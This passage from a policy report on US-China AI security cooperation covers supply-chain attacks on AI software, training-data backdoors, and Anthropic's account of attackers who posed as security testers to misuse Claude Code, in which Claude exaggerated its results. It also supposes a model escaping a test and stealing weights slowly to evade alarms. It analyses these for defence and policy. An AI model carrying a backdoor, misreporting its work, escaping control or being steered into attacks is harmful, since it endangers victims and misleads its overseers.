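| September 23 | MemOS | China | Malware stole keys and copied users' prompts |
| October 21 | LiteLLM | United States | The project's own release system published malware |
| November 17 | Microsoft Agent Framework | United States | Two malicious versions appeared 33 minutes apart |

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many different AI models, so the machines that run it often hold valuable passwords. In March attackers got a publishing token through Trivy, a program that checks software for flaws. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. The malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, in which time there would have been roughly

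1,700 × 152 = 258,400 installations.

The 119,000 malicious downloads were about 46 percent of that, because nearly half of the installations simply fetched the newest version.

LiteLLM tightened its security afterward, but attackers got in again. In May an employee accidentally published a master key. The company noticed and decided to cancel the key, but never did, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). In October attackers used the key to steal the access tokens of two engineers. Releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a device in the office, but that week the company was letting any two engineers approve one. Because the attackers had taken both tokens in the same break-in, they could start a release with one and approve it with the other.

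The malware in Microsoft's package ran every time someone started Python on the machine, even if they never used the package. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) cites reports on it from eight security companies. One of them, SafeDep, pointed out that the malware also requested new credentials from the cloud provider, so replacing the stored passwords would not be enough. A thief with such credentials could be close to reaching a developer's model weights.

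Amazon has linked the surge in these attacks to a North Korean group, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*. If Amazon is right, the American and Chinese developers who share this software also face the same attacker.

### What each defense guarantees

Until recently most developers stored model weights in the pickle format, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file can run whatever code an attacker put in it. A newer format, Safetensors, holds only a short description and the raw numbers, so loading a file won't run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the security company Trail of Bits audited Safetensors. The format also works with PaddlePaddle, the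 framework of the Chinese company Baidu.

Hugging Face created the safetensors format and made it the default on its platform. In April 2026 the company handed the trademark and code to the Linux Foundation (*Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). A Chinese developer therefore no longer depends on one American company's decisions about the format, although the Linux Foundation is also American.

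A safe format doesn't show who made a file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) explains that model-sharing sites don't show whether an uploaded model matches the one its developer trained. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models. The tool computes a fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints with the developer's private key. If someone changes a single weight, the file's fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

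*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a valid signature guarantees that a model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has changed it since. An American company could use one to confirm that its copy of Qwen is the one Alibaba released, but the signature would not reveal whether Alibaba had hidden something in the model. Google (2025) adds that the method assumes nobody has broken into the computers that trained the model. That kind of assumption failed in LiteLLM's second compromise, when its own release system "built, signed and published" the malware, according to LiteLLM (2026).

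Reproducible builds check the step between source code and finished package. Several people build the package separately from the same source, and if their files match exactly, nobody added anything during the build. This protects users from a compromised build machine even if they don't trust the publisher, so it suits rivals well. An engineer in Beijing can repeat an American build without asking permission. However, the check could have missed the XZ backdoor. Jia Tan put part of it in the published source archive but not in the public code repository, so everyone who built from the archive would have got identical copies of the backdoor. They would also have needed to compare the archive with the repository. LiteLLM's March releases had a similar mismatch, which the Mozilla.ai blog post *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats as the main lesson of that attack.

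A list of components, often called a software bill of materials, guarantees only that a company can quickly check whether it uses a bad package. Lin advises MemOS users to search such lists for the affected versions. A company should usually keep its own list private because a thief could use it to choose which package to attack.

PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing a new version. A three-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. It would also delay urgent fixes, so PyPI advises making exceptions for those. Waiting works because security companies examine new packages immediately. Users in China benefit from this work without paying the companies for it.

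### Poisoned models and training data

None of these defenses can detect a backdoor that a model learned in training. An attacker might publish documents in which a rare phrase always precedes harmful output, and hope that a developer includes them in the training text. The finished model would behave normally until someone typed the phrase.

*China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 250 such documents, about 0.00016 percent of the training text, were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. Smaller models needed about the same number, so an attacker may not need more documents as models grow. But the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. Training a model to write subtly flawed code on command could be harder, and the experiment did not test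 it.

Getting bad data into a public dataset is cheap. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker with $60 could have controlled 0.01 percent of a widely used image dataset by buying expired web addresses that it still linked to. Developers in both countries collect text and images from the same public web, so an attacker targeting one country's models could easily poison the other's as well.

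Evidence from the model-sharing sites is harder to interpret. Fedasiuk reports that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, though suspicious files are not necessarily malicious. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a model called goober2 that used pickle to try to give a remote computer control of the user's machine. It apparently came from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made it as a test. Goober2 was also ordinary malware in a model file, which Safetensors would stop, but Safetensors would not stop a backdoor in the model's weights.

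Researchers can work with rivals to study poisoning at little risk, because they can train small models on invented triggers and publish the results. They would find it harder to share what they learn from a real case, because a laboratory that explains how it spotted poisoned text also shows the attacker how to avoid detection next time.

### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

In 2021 a Chinese engineer helped protect computers all over the world from a flaw in Log4j, and the Chinese government punished his employer. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit, maintain it. If an attacker got a program to record a particular line of text, for example by typing it into a login form, the program could download and run the attacker's code.

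Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud told Apache about the Log4j flaw on November 24, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. He reported it privately, which gave Apache's volunteers time to write a patch. They released one on December 6, several days before the flaw became widely known. Asia Financial quotes the American computer scientist Talia Ringer praising him for this. SecurityWeek reports that criminals and state-sponsored groups exploited the flaw, probably starting before the patch came out.

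China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned of the flaw only on December 9, from an organization other than Alibaba Cloud, according to Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*. Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats. The Hacker News (2021) credits the news to the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese business paper.

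Losing a partnership for six months is a mild penalty for a company of Alibaba's size. But other Chinese engineers learned from it that reporting a flaw to the software's foreign maintainers, which is normal practice everywhere, could get their employers into trouble. Chen's report also shows how much a government could gain from learning of a flaw early. If Alibaba Cloud had told the ministry within two days, officials would have known about one of the most serious flaws in years ten days before a patch was available.

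### China's 48-hour rule

The rule behind the dispute took effect on September 1, 2021. It requires companies to report flaws in their own products within 48 hours. It only encourages people who find flaws in someone else's product to report them to the ministry, which is also how the South China Morning Post describes it. Log4j belonged to Apache, so it isn't clear that Alibaba Cloud broke the rule. The ministry may have punished the company mainly for being a poor partner.

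American officials suspect that the reports reach Chinese hackers. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated Log4j, warned in 2022 that the rule could give Beijing time to exploit flaws before anyone patched them. Microsoft wrote the same year that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days, and that the rule was a likely reason. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, traced how the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including one that works with China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security.

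This evidence is circumstantial. Cary and Del Rosso found a route by which spies could get the reports, and Microsoft found a rise in attacks at about the right time. Neither traced a particular flaw from a company's report to a state attack. Still, an intelligence agency with access to unpatched flaws would have an obvious reason to use them.

Chinese officials present the rule as a way to get flaws fixed faster, and its text forbids anyone to use flaws to endanger networks. China's foreign ministry denies that the state sponsors hacking and calls the United States an "empire of hacking". It has a point about double standards, since US agencies also keep some flaws secret. But US law does not require every software maker to report its unpatched flaws to the government. The European Union has a 24-hour reporting rule, but it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

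China's rule that companies must report software flaws to the government has already reduced sharing between companies. Microsoft gives selected security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers. In 2025, Chinese hackers attacked its SharePoint software around the time of a patch, and Microsoft investigated whether someone in the program had leaked the details. It then stopped giving sample attack code to companies in China, citing the rule.

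Warnings about compromised open-source software are still public. When attackers compromised LiteLLM in March 2026, Schaumann (2026) posted *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* to a mailing list that anyone can read, including Chinese defenders and spies. PyPI had already blocked the malicious versions, so the spies gained little from the warning.

### Would banning foreign maintainers make the code safer?

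Rivals keep sharing fixes to open-source software because a fix to public code is hard to keep from anyone. American maintainers could not withhold a PyTorch patch from China without also withholding it from most American users. Each country can also check the other's contributions before using them, and the export rules exempt published code. A government that wanted to stop the exchange would have to act against the people who write the code or the companies that use it.

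In October 2024 the Linux project removed about a dozen people from its list of maintainers, most of them with Russian email addresses. A senior Linux developer later explained that lawyers had advised the project to exclude people whose employers were under US sanctions. Linux lost some of the people who knew particular parts of it best, but their code stayed in, and Russians can still download every update, including other developers' repairs. Huawei's engineers still contribute, although the company is on the US Entity List.

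Supporters of tighter rules can point to real risks. In 2025 the security company Hunted Labs warned that fast-glob, a small file-search tool used in US Defense Department software, had a single maintainer, who worked for the Russian company Yandex. The Russian government could pressure him. But Hunted Labs found nothing malicious in the code, and the danger came largely from having only one maintainer, so adding a second reviewer would reduce it regardless of the maintainer's nationality.

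A ban by nationality would also miss the most patient attackers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or which country he worked for. An intelligence agency that can spend two years building a reputation can choose an American name. Freund caught the backdoor by investigating how the software behaved, which didn't require knowing where its author lived.

Banning Chinese models would be even harder to enforce. Fedasiuk, who worries a great deal about their risks, argues that people could download them from dozens of other sites, and that a broad ban would also cover thousands of models that developers with no link to Beijing have built on them. He would instead require companies to disclose which models they use, and set minimum safety standards for models on American cloud services.

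If bans did split the shared code, each country would have to find and repair flaws in its own version. The two versions would share many old flaws for years. An American patch would show both Chinese defenders and attackers where to look, and the Chinese version would stay vulnerable until its developers wrote a separate repair.

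## Can rivals share intelligence about criminals who misuse AI?

A public patch helps every defender who installs it, but a public warning about a fraud gang also alerts the gang, which can quickly open new accounts. Defenders therefore share much of their information about criminals privately, and they have to decide whom to trust with it. The United States and China already exchange some information about fraudsters, drug dealers and money launderers. In September 2026 they also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they have not said publicly which incidents count.

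### What a threat report contains

Suppose an American AI provider discovers that a gang is using its chatbot for romance fraud. The gang's members write in Chinese, the chatbot turns their messages into affectionate English, and the victims end up sending money to a fake investment site. The provider could put several kinds of information in a threat report:

| Part of the report | What a recipient can do with it | What it reveals about the provider |
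|---|---|---|
| Fake websites, phone numbers and cryptocurrency addresses | Block them and trace the money | Very little, since the victims saw them too |
| Email addresses and payment details of the gang's accounts | Look for the same people on other services | Which accounts the provider has linked |
| Excerpts from conversations | Recognize the gang's script | Which conversations the provider stores and reads |
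| The gang's methods | Look for other gangs that work the same way | Which stages of the fraud the provider can see |
| The signs that gave the gang away | Find accounts that nobody has reported yet | What a user must change to avoid detection |
| The names of the people behind it | Arrest them | Possibly an informant or an intercepted call |

The security researcher David Bianco's 2013 "pyramid of pain" ranks information about attackers by how much trouble it causes them when defenders have it. Criminals can replace a web address in minutes, but they need much longer to learn a new way of working. Defenders therefore most want to know criminals' methods and the signs that give them away, but this information is also among the most revealing to share with a rival.

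### A list of accounts and the way the provider found them

Suppose the provider closed 300 of the gang's accounts after noticing that their users all paid with cards from one small bank, were active only during Cambodian working hours, and pasted in the same opening message.

If the provider sends Chinese police the 300 email addresses and a dozen cryptocurrency addresses, the police can compare them with their own fraud files and perhaps make arrests. They do not need to know about the bank cards or the working hours. If the provider explains those signs too, a Chinese intelligence officer who uses the same chatbot to write phishing emails can avoid them, since the officer has to get past the same monitoring as the gang.

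Even a bare list of accounts can reveal how the provider detects misuse. If the police raid the gang and find that it had 400 accounts, they can compare the 300 on the list with the 100 that the provider missed, and may work out what the provider was looking for. The gang could do this too, because it knows which accounts stopped working. The provider can make the pattern harder to see by leaving out some accounts at random.

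Lists of accounts go out of date quickly, so they become much less useful if officials review each one before sending it to a rival. If the gang abandons half its remaining accounts every week, only about 19 of the original 300 (0.5⁴, or about 6 percent) will still be in use after a four-week review. Payment records stay useful longer because many cryptocurrencies keep a permanent public record of every transfer.

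### How far a report may travel

Security teams commonly mark reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels kept by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A report marked red is only for the people who receive it directly. "Amber+strict" lets them share it inside their organization, and plain amber also lets them share it with clients who need it to protect themselves. A green report can go to the wider security community, and a clear one to anyone. FIRST has members in both the United States and China, including China's national response team, so engineers in both countries already understand the labels.

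Companies follow the labels voluntarily. A company that ignores one may stop getting reports, but the label isn't legally binding unless the company also signed a contract. A label also cannot stop a government from demanding the report. China's National Intelligence Law tells organizations to support intelligence work, and US agencies have their own legal powers to get data from companies. An American provider that marks a report amber and sends it to Alibaba should assume that China's Ministry of State Security could read it, and Alibaba should assume the same about the NSA when it sends a report to an American provider.

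Intelligence agencies have a stricter custom that requires them to get the supplier's permission before passing on a secret. This slows sharing even between allies. If one paragraph of an American report came from the British, Britain can stop the United States from sharing that paragraph with China.

### What companies publish and exchange now

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, when it and Microsoft described five groups linked to the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. By October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks, involving both scammers and states.

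A case from August 2025 shows why companies want to exchange this information. A scam center in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write text messages that invited people to a WhatsApp chat. The scammers then moved them to Telegram and gave them small tasks, such as liking TikTok videos, before asking them for deposits. OpenAI could see the writing and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could see the chats, but neither could see the whole scheme. The two companies worked together to disrupt it.

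Anthropic's threat report of the same month described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare and emergency services. He threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic told the public how he worked but sent the technical indicators to the authorities. It also said it had built a new classifier to catch similar behavior, but did not say which behavior would trigger it.

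Anyone in Beijing can read these reports, but American companies exchange more sensitive material through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The agreement binds them more firmly than a colored label does, but no Chinese developer signed it.

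No leading Chinese developer appears to publish a comparable series of misuse reports. The Chinese developers that release open weights also cannot monitor the copies people run on their own computers, so an exchange of reports would probably be lopsided.

Police have their own channels. Both countries belong to Interpol, and they have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases since 2001, but they have no extradition treaty. Interpol's constitution forbids it from getting involved in political or military matters, which should keep espionage cases out of its files if police can recognize them.

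### An intrusion that looked like crime

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, which someone was using to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic reported in November that the attackers had got into a few of them, and that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The human operators stepped in at only a few points, such as to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking in.

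The attackers split the job into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude they worked for a security company testing its clients' defenses. They relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's embassy in Washington denied that China was involved. Several security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders or test the attribution. Anthropic had a reason to withhold these from the public, but without them skeptics had to rely on the company's word.

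Much of the espionage campaign would have looked to an investigator like that summer's extortion case, since both attackers used Claude Code against many organizations. Anthropic needed about ten days to map the campaign. If it had a policy of quickly reporting apparent crimes to Chinese police, it could have warned the attackers' own government during that time. If one in 20 cases that look criminal is actually a state operation, a provider that reports 100 such cases a year will tip off five state operations.

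Some hackers work for a government and also commit crimes for profit. In 2020 US prosecutors charged members of APT41, a group that targeted foreign governments and stole from video game companies for money. The Secret Service later accused APT41 of stealing at least $20 million in American pandemic aid. A 2024 leak from i-Soon, a Shanghai company, showed that Chinese police and intelligence agencies buy hacking from private contractors. If an American provider reported an i-Soon employee to the Chinese police for fraud, the report might go to an officer who buys i-Soon's services.

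### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015, President Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. Under its terms, a state could not steal model weights to help a domestic AI company, but it would not be clearly forbidden to steal the same weights for its army.

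The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime. They set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for problems with those requests, which makes the agreement the closest precedent for the AI channel of 2026.

The first dialogue, in December 2015, discussed the theft of more than 20 million people's records from the US government's personnel office. American officials suspected Chinese intelligence. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that the investigation had found the theft to be an ordinary crime. A rule that only crimes may be discussed will not settle much if the two sides can classify the same intrusion differently.

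The evidence on compliance is mixed. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye pointed to other likely causes, such as Xi's reorganization of the army and the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect. Another security company, CrowdStrike, saw Chinese groups trying to break into American technology and drug companies the day after the two presidents announced the deal.

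In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later prosecutors charged two men with working in association with the Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets over many years. China denied the accusation. The agreement probably contributed to a lull, but it had no inspectors and no agreed way to settle accusations, and it broke down during the trade war.

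### Money laundering and scam centers

Police cooperation has worked better when both countries want the same people. In June 2024 US prosecutors charged 24 people in a case about laundering more than $50 million in drug money for Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, partly through underground Chinese bankers. Chinese police arrested a suspect after the Americans passed on information. The US Treasury and China's central bank had begun a regular exchange on money laundering that spring.

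China has cut off this cooperation before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China suspended work with the United States on drugs, cross-border crime and legal assistance. Much of that work resumed only 15 months later, after Xi met President Biden in November 2023.

Gangs in Southeast Asia run scam centers that defraud both Chinese and Americans online, often using trafficked workers who are forced to take part. The US Treasury estimates that Americans lost at least $10 billion to these operations in 2024. A US congressional commission argued in 2025 that China had mainly pursued the centers that targeted Chinese victims, and that this had encouraged the gangs to target Americans instead. The commission was set up to study China as a security threat and may be inclined to think so, though a police force would naturally start with the gangs that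 target its own citizens.

In another case, the United States and China both wanted to stop Chen Zhi, the alleged fraudster who ran the Prince Group in Cambodia, but they ended up arguing about state hacking. In October 2025 the United States charged Chen with running scam compounds and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The next month the Chinese cybersecurity center that had called Volt Typhoon a fabrication suggested that American government hackers had stolen that bitcoin years earlier. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China, not to the United States.

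Sharing a suspect's name with Chinese police can also put the suspect's life at risk. In January 2026 China executed 11 members of a family crime group that had run scam centers in Myanmar. European partners who oppose the death penalty might refuse to let an American company pass on evidence they supplied.

### Two cybercrime treaties

The oldest treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention of 2001, has about 80 members, including the United States. They agree to outlaw offenses such as breaking into computers, to preserve electronic evidence quickly when another member asks, and to keep a contact point open around the clock. Russia and China have not joined. Russia objects to an article that lets police in one member state get data stored in another without asking that state, as long as someone with the legal authority to disclose the data consents. China has long preferred a treaty written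 at the United Nations, where it would have a say from the start.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, five years after Russia started the process. China, Russia and more than 60 others signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there and said it was still reviewing the text. The treaty takes effect 90 days after 40 countries ratify it.

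Human rights groups object that the treaty requires countries to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Some governments punish criticism of the state that severely. A country may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the request aims to punish someone for political opinions, but critics answer that governments willing to misuse the treaty will help each other. Technology companies, including Microsoft, also warned that the treaty gives security researchers too little protection from prosecution.

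The treaties would help police get evidence about a known suspect. If Chinese police asked for a scammer's chatbot records, an American court could order the provider to produce them without making it explain how it finds scammers. But China and the United States have no cybercrime treaty in force between them, so they depend on their older legal assistance agreement and on whatever their leaders arrange.

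### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They did not set up a formal dialogue at the meeting.

On September 5, Reuters reported a more specific American idea in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. A source said Washington had floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. This claim rests on one anonymous source, and a White House official denied that an AI meeting was planned for mid-September. The source also said Washington worried that a future Chinese model might match Mythos at hacking.

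AI companies could exchange information faster than governments. If OpenAI saw a gang move from ChatGPT to DeepSeek's app, it could send DeepSeek the gang's email addresses within the hour. But a Chinese company would have to consider China's espionage law before replying, and an American one would need to check the US Entity List. Companies would also have to help competitors they accuse of copying their models.

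On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system of notices about AI incidents that could threaten national security. The talks left out export controls on chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, since neither government was likely to compromise on them.

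Xi went to Washington a few days later. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet uses nearly the same words but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's list does not mention laboratories policing themselves. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, had already noticed that companies were absent from the plan, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

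China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits Chinese and American police with jointly solving several drug cases and arresting dozens of suspects. Foreign minister Wang Yi said that at the summit the two leaders told their law enforcement agencies to keep fighting cross-border crime together, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He also said that the leaders agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). None of these accounts gives police a role in preventing AI misuse.

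In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said cooperation against telecom and online fraud had brought good results and could go deeper, and that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks. It does not mention the incident channel. In an interview the next day, Bessent named a different result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions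 that use AI. He also called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

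### What would the incident channel carry?

Bessent has described a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a first message, the U.S. government might report that an American company's model had escaped from a test and was attacking computers in Shanghai without orders, and list the internet addresses it was using. This scenario is plausible, since OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face.

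A warning of that kind is easier to send than most threat intelligence. The sender admits to an embarrassing accident but need not explain how it watches criminals or foreign spies. It also has a strong reason to send one, because silence could make the accident look like an attack. A list of fraud accounts would fit better in the police channels. Some cases fall between these two, because a criminal does serious damage with the other country's model, such as a gang that uses Claude to shut down hospitals in Chengdu. Nothing published so far settles whether the channel would cover them.

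Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. The threshold is hard to choose. If every AI-assisted intrusion counted, and American providers found 1,000 a year that touched China, the Chinese duty officer would get almost three alerts a day and might stop reading them carefully. If only national security threats counted, each government would have to reveal what it considers a threat, and the attacks on hospitals might not qualify.

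*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria anywhere for deciding when an AI incident needs more than a national response. It proposes common criteria that would still let each country choose its own response. Governments could agree on these more easily than on a joint response, but the criteria would not oblige anyone to admit that an incident had met them.

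The governments have not said who would answer the calls. The US Treasury led the negotiations, but a finance official would struggle to tell a runaway model from a deliberate intrusion. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* identifies this lack of expertise as a weakness of the existing hotlines. They are also slow. The line between the two defense ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and an AI agent could finish its task before the call connected.

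China has also left calls unanswered when relations were bad. Logogram cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the defense line during Pelosi's visit in 2022 or the dispute over a Chinese balloon the next year. But direct contact has sometimes helped. Lawfare notes that American officials reportedly used the line in 2020 to reassure the Chinese army after learning that it feared a surprise attack.

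Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings on a narrow subject, drawing on the two militaries' long-running talks about safety at sea. Officials who meet every few months would at least know whom to call. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a channel requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He wants the two countries to name contact points, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures beforehand.

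Rival states also haven't agreed on what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes summarizes a warning from Christopher LaRoche that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose Washington reports a runaway model and Beijing asks for the model's activity logs to check the story. The logs could prove that nobody ordered the attack, but they might also show which Chinese systems the model got into and how. American officials would have to decide within hours whether to hand over the logs or withhold them and risk looking guilty.

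## What happened when nuclear rivals shared security technology?

In the early 1960s, engineers began fitting US nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as a rogue American one. But they did not want to help Soviet engineers build better bombs, so they had to decide how much to tell the Soviets about PALs.

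### Why a simple lock is easier to share

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether states share this kind of technology depends largely on how complex it is. A state can share a simple safety device by describing the idea, because the rival's engineers can work out the rest. A complex device requires know-how that engineers have to pass on in person, and explaining it reveals details of the weapon system around it. Ding concludes that states share complex devices only when earlier contact between their technical experts has built enough trust.

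The first permissive action links (PALs) were little more than combination locks. If the code had four digits, a thief trying one every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Later PALs disable the weapon after a few wrong codes. Designers also bury them deep inside the weapon, so that trying to remove one wrecks it. To show a foreign colleague why nobody can bypass such a lock, an engineer would have to explain the wiring that sets off the weapon.

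Ding compares four cases:

| Country | Period | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic PALs | Shared the idea |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex devices | Withheld them |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Withheld them |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex warhead safety and security technology | Exchanged information over many years |

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the new locks in a public speech in Michigan. A description was enough to share the idea with the Soviet Union, because Soviet weapons engineers did not need a blueprint to design a switch that requires a code.

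In the 1990s Russia and the United States exchanged much more sensitive information, but by then their weapons scientists knew one another. The directors of the main Russian and American weapons laboratories had visited each other's sites in early 1992, two years before the exchange on warheads began.

China fits the theory less well, because American and Chinese nuclear scientists had been meeting for years. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, tells this history in his memoir, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). A Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos in 1978, and two more came the next year. Harold Agnew, who directed the laboratory during the 1978 visit, later became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. He walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples for American scientists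 who wanted to know how explosions there would shake the ground.

The Chinese delegations to Los Alamos mostly discussed basic physics, fusion and energy, so Ding can argue that the two sides never built trust on weapons. Another, simpler explanation is that contact between the weapons laboratories broke down after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Agnew's rocks also show why a host might worry about friendly scientific visitors.

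Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that extremists might seize one. They still withheld advanced permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. One reason, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that applies the history of PALs to AI, was that officials feared Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it trusted the locks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also limited the help the United States could legally give.

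Ding found that the recipients also had fears, above all that the devices might contain hidden backdoors. A Pakistani general who accepted American locks would have to wonder whether the Americans had kept a secret code that disabled every weapon fitted with one. Some users of American encryption standards had a similar worry about the NSA. A country avoids this risk if it receives only the idea of a lock and builds its own.

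Four cases are too few to prove that trust was the deciding factor. Russia was also poor after the Soviet collapse and needed American help, while China was involved in a spying scandal and Pakistan had an unrecognized arsenal. Ding's distinction between an idea and a working device is still useful.

### Guarding Russian plutonium against thieves

A permissive action link (PAL) stops someone who already has a weapon from using it. Work to secure nuclear material was closer to weight security, because it aimed to stop thieves from taking something valuable out of a building. Making a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Russia had hundreds of tons of both when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

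The Soviet Union had relied heavily on closed borders and tight surveillance of its people to protect its nuclear material. Antipov, Ponomarev-Stepnoi and Sukhoruchkin, of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, write that this system stopped working well, partly because Russia's borders had changed and nuclear material now had a market price. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. The plant expected to lose some uranium in processing, so its records did not reveal the thefts. Someone could steal model weights in a similar way, by sending out data too slowly to set off an alarm.

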